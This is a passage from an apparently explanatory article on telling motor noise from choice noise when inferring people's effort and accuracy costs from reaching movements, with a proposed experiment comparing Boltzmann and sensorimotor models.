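A model that includes both kinds of noise avoids having to choose between them, but the data may not separate them well. Suppose a person has 10% motor noise and choice noise with β(q + r) = 2, and we record 50 reaches from 10 units away and 50 from 40. We could estimate the motor noise to within about 12%. The estimate of β(q + r) would be much less certain, with a one-standard-error range of about 1.3 to 3.9, because choice noise makes up only half the variance of the short reaches and 6% of the variance of the long ones. Recording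 more reaches with small commands would help most, provided the hand had little motor noise of constant size. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues also expect models with many unknown parameters to have ambiguous solutions, and suggest using Bayesian methods to find out which parameters the data can determine.

### A comparison on the same people

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted both a Boltzmann model and a sensorimotor model to the same human movements and compared the inferred costs. The simulations cannot replace such a study, because whoever writes a simulation decides where the noise comes from.

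Such a study would need reaches of a fixed duration at several distances. Researchers would fit a choice-noise model, a motor-noise model and a model with both to the short reaches, then use each to predict the long ones. The combined model is needed because people probably have both kinds of noise. All three should have the same cost features and the same model of the arm. The test is very sensitive in the one-step example. If the spread comes only from motor noise, each reach from 40 units favors the motor-noise model by a factor of about 450 on average. If it comes only from choice, each reach favors the choice-noise model by a factor of 2.5, so ten reaches give a factor of about 10,000.

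Good predictions would not show that the inferred costs are correct. An experimenter can't know how much a person dislikes effort or error, but can change the paid part of the cost by known amounts. Suppose the penalty for squared error takes three equally spaced values, and people value money in proportion to its amount. The inferred weight on accuracy relative to effort should then rise in two equal steps, which should be the same size at every reach distance. If the steps differ between short and long reaches, the model is counting something other than the payments as part of the person's costs.

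The study should also include an obstacle with two comparable routes around it, because the motor model is most likely to fail there. The candidate models should include a Boltzmann model with a separate β for each distance. This model could match the spread at every distance used to fit it, but it would need a rule for how β changes with distance to predict the spread at a new distance.

Some of this could start with existing recordings. The force experiment that Straub, Niehues and colleagues reanalyzed covers a 16-fold range of forces, wide enough to show clearly whether the spread grows with the command. But unless the stakes also vary, such growth could come from choice noise with a penalty on relative error.
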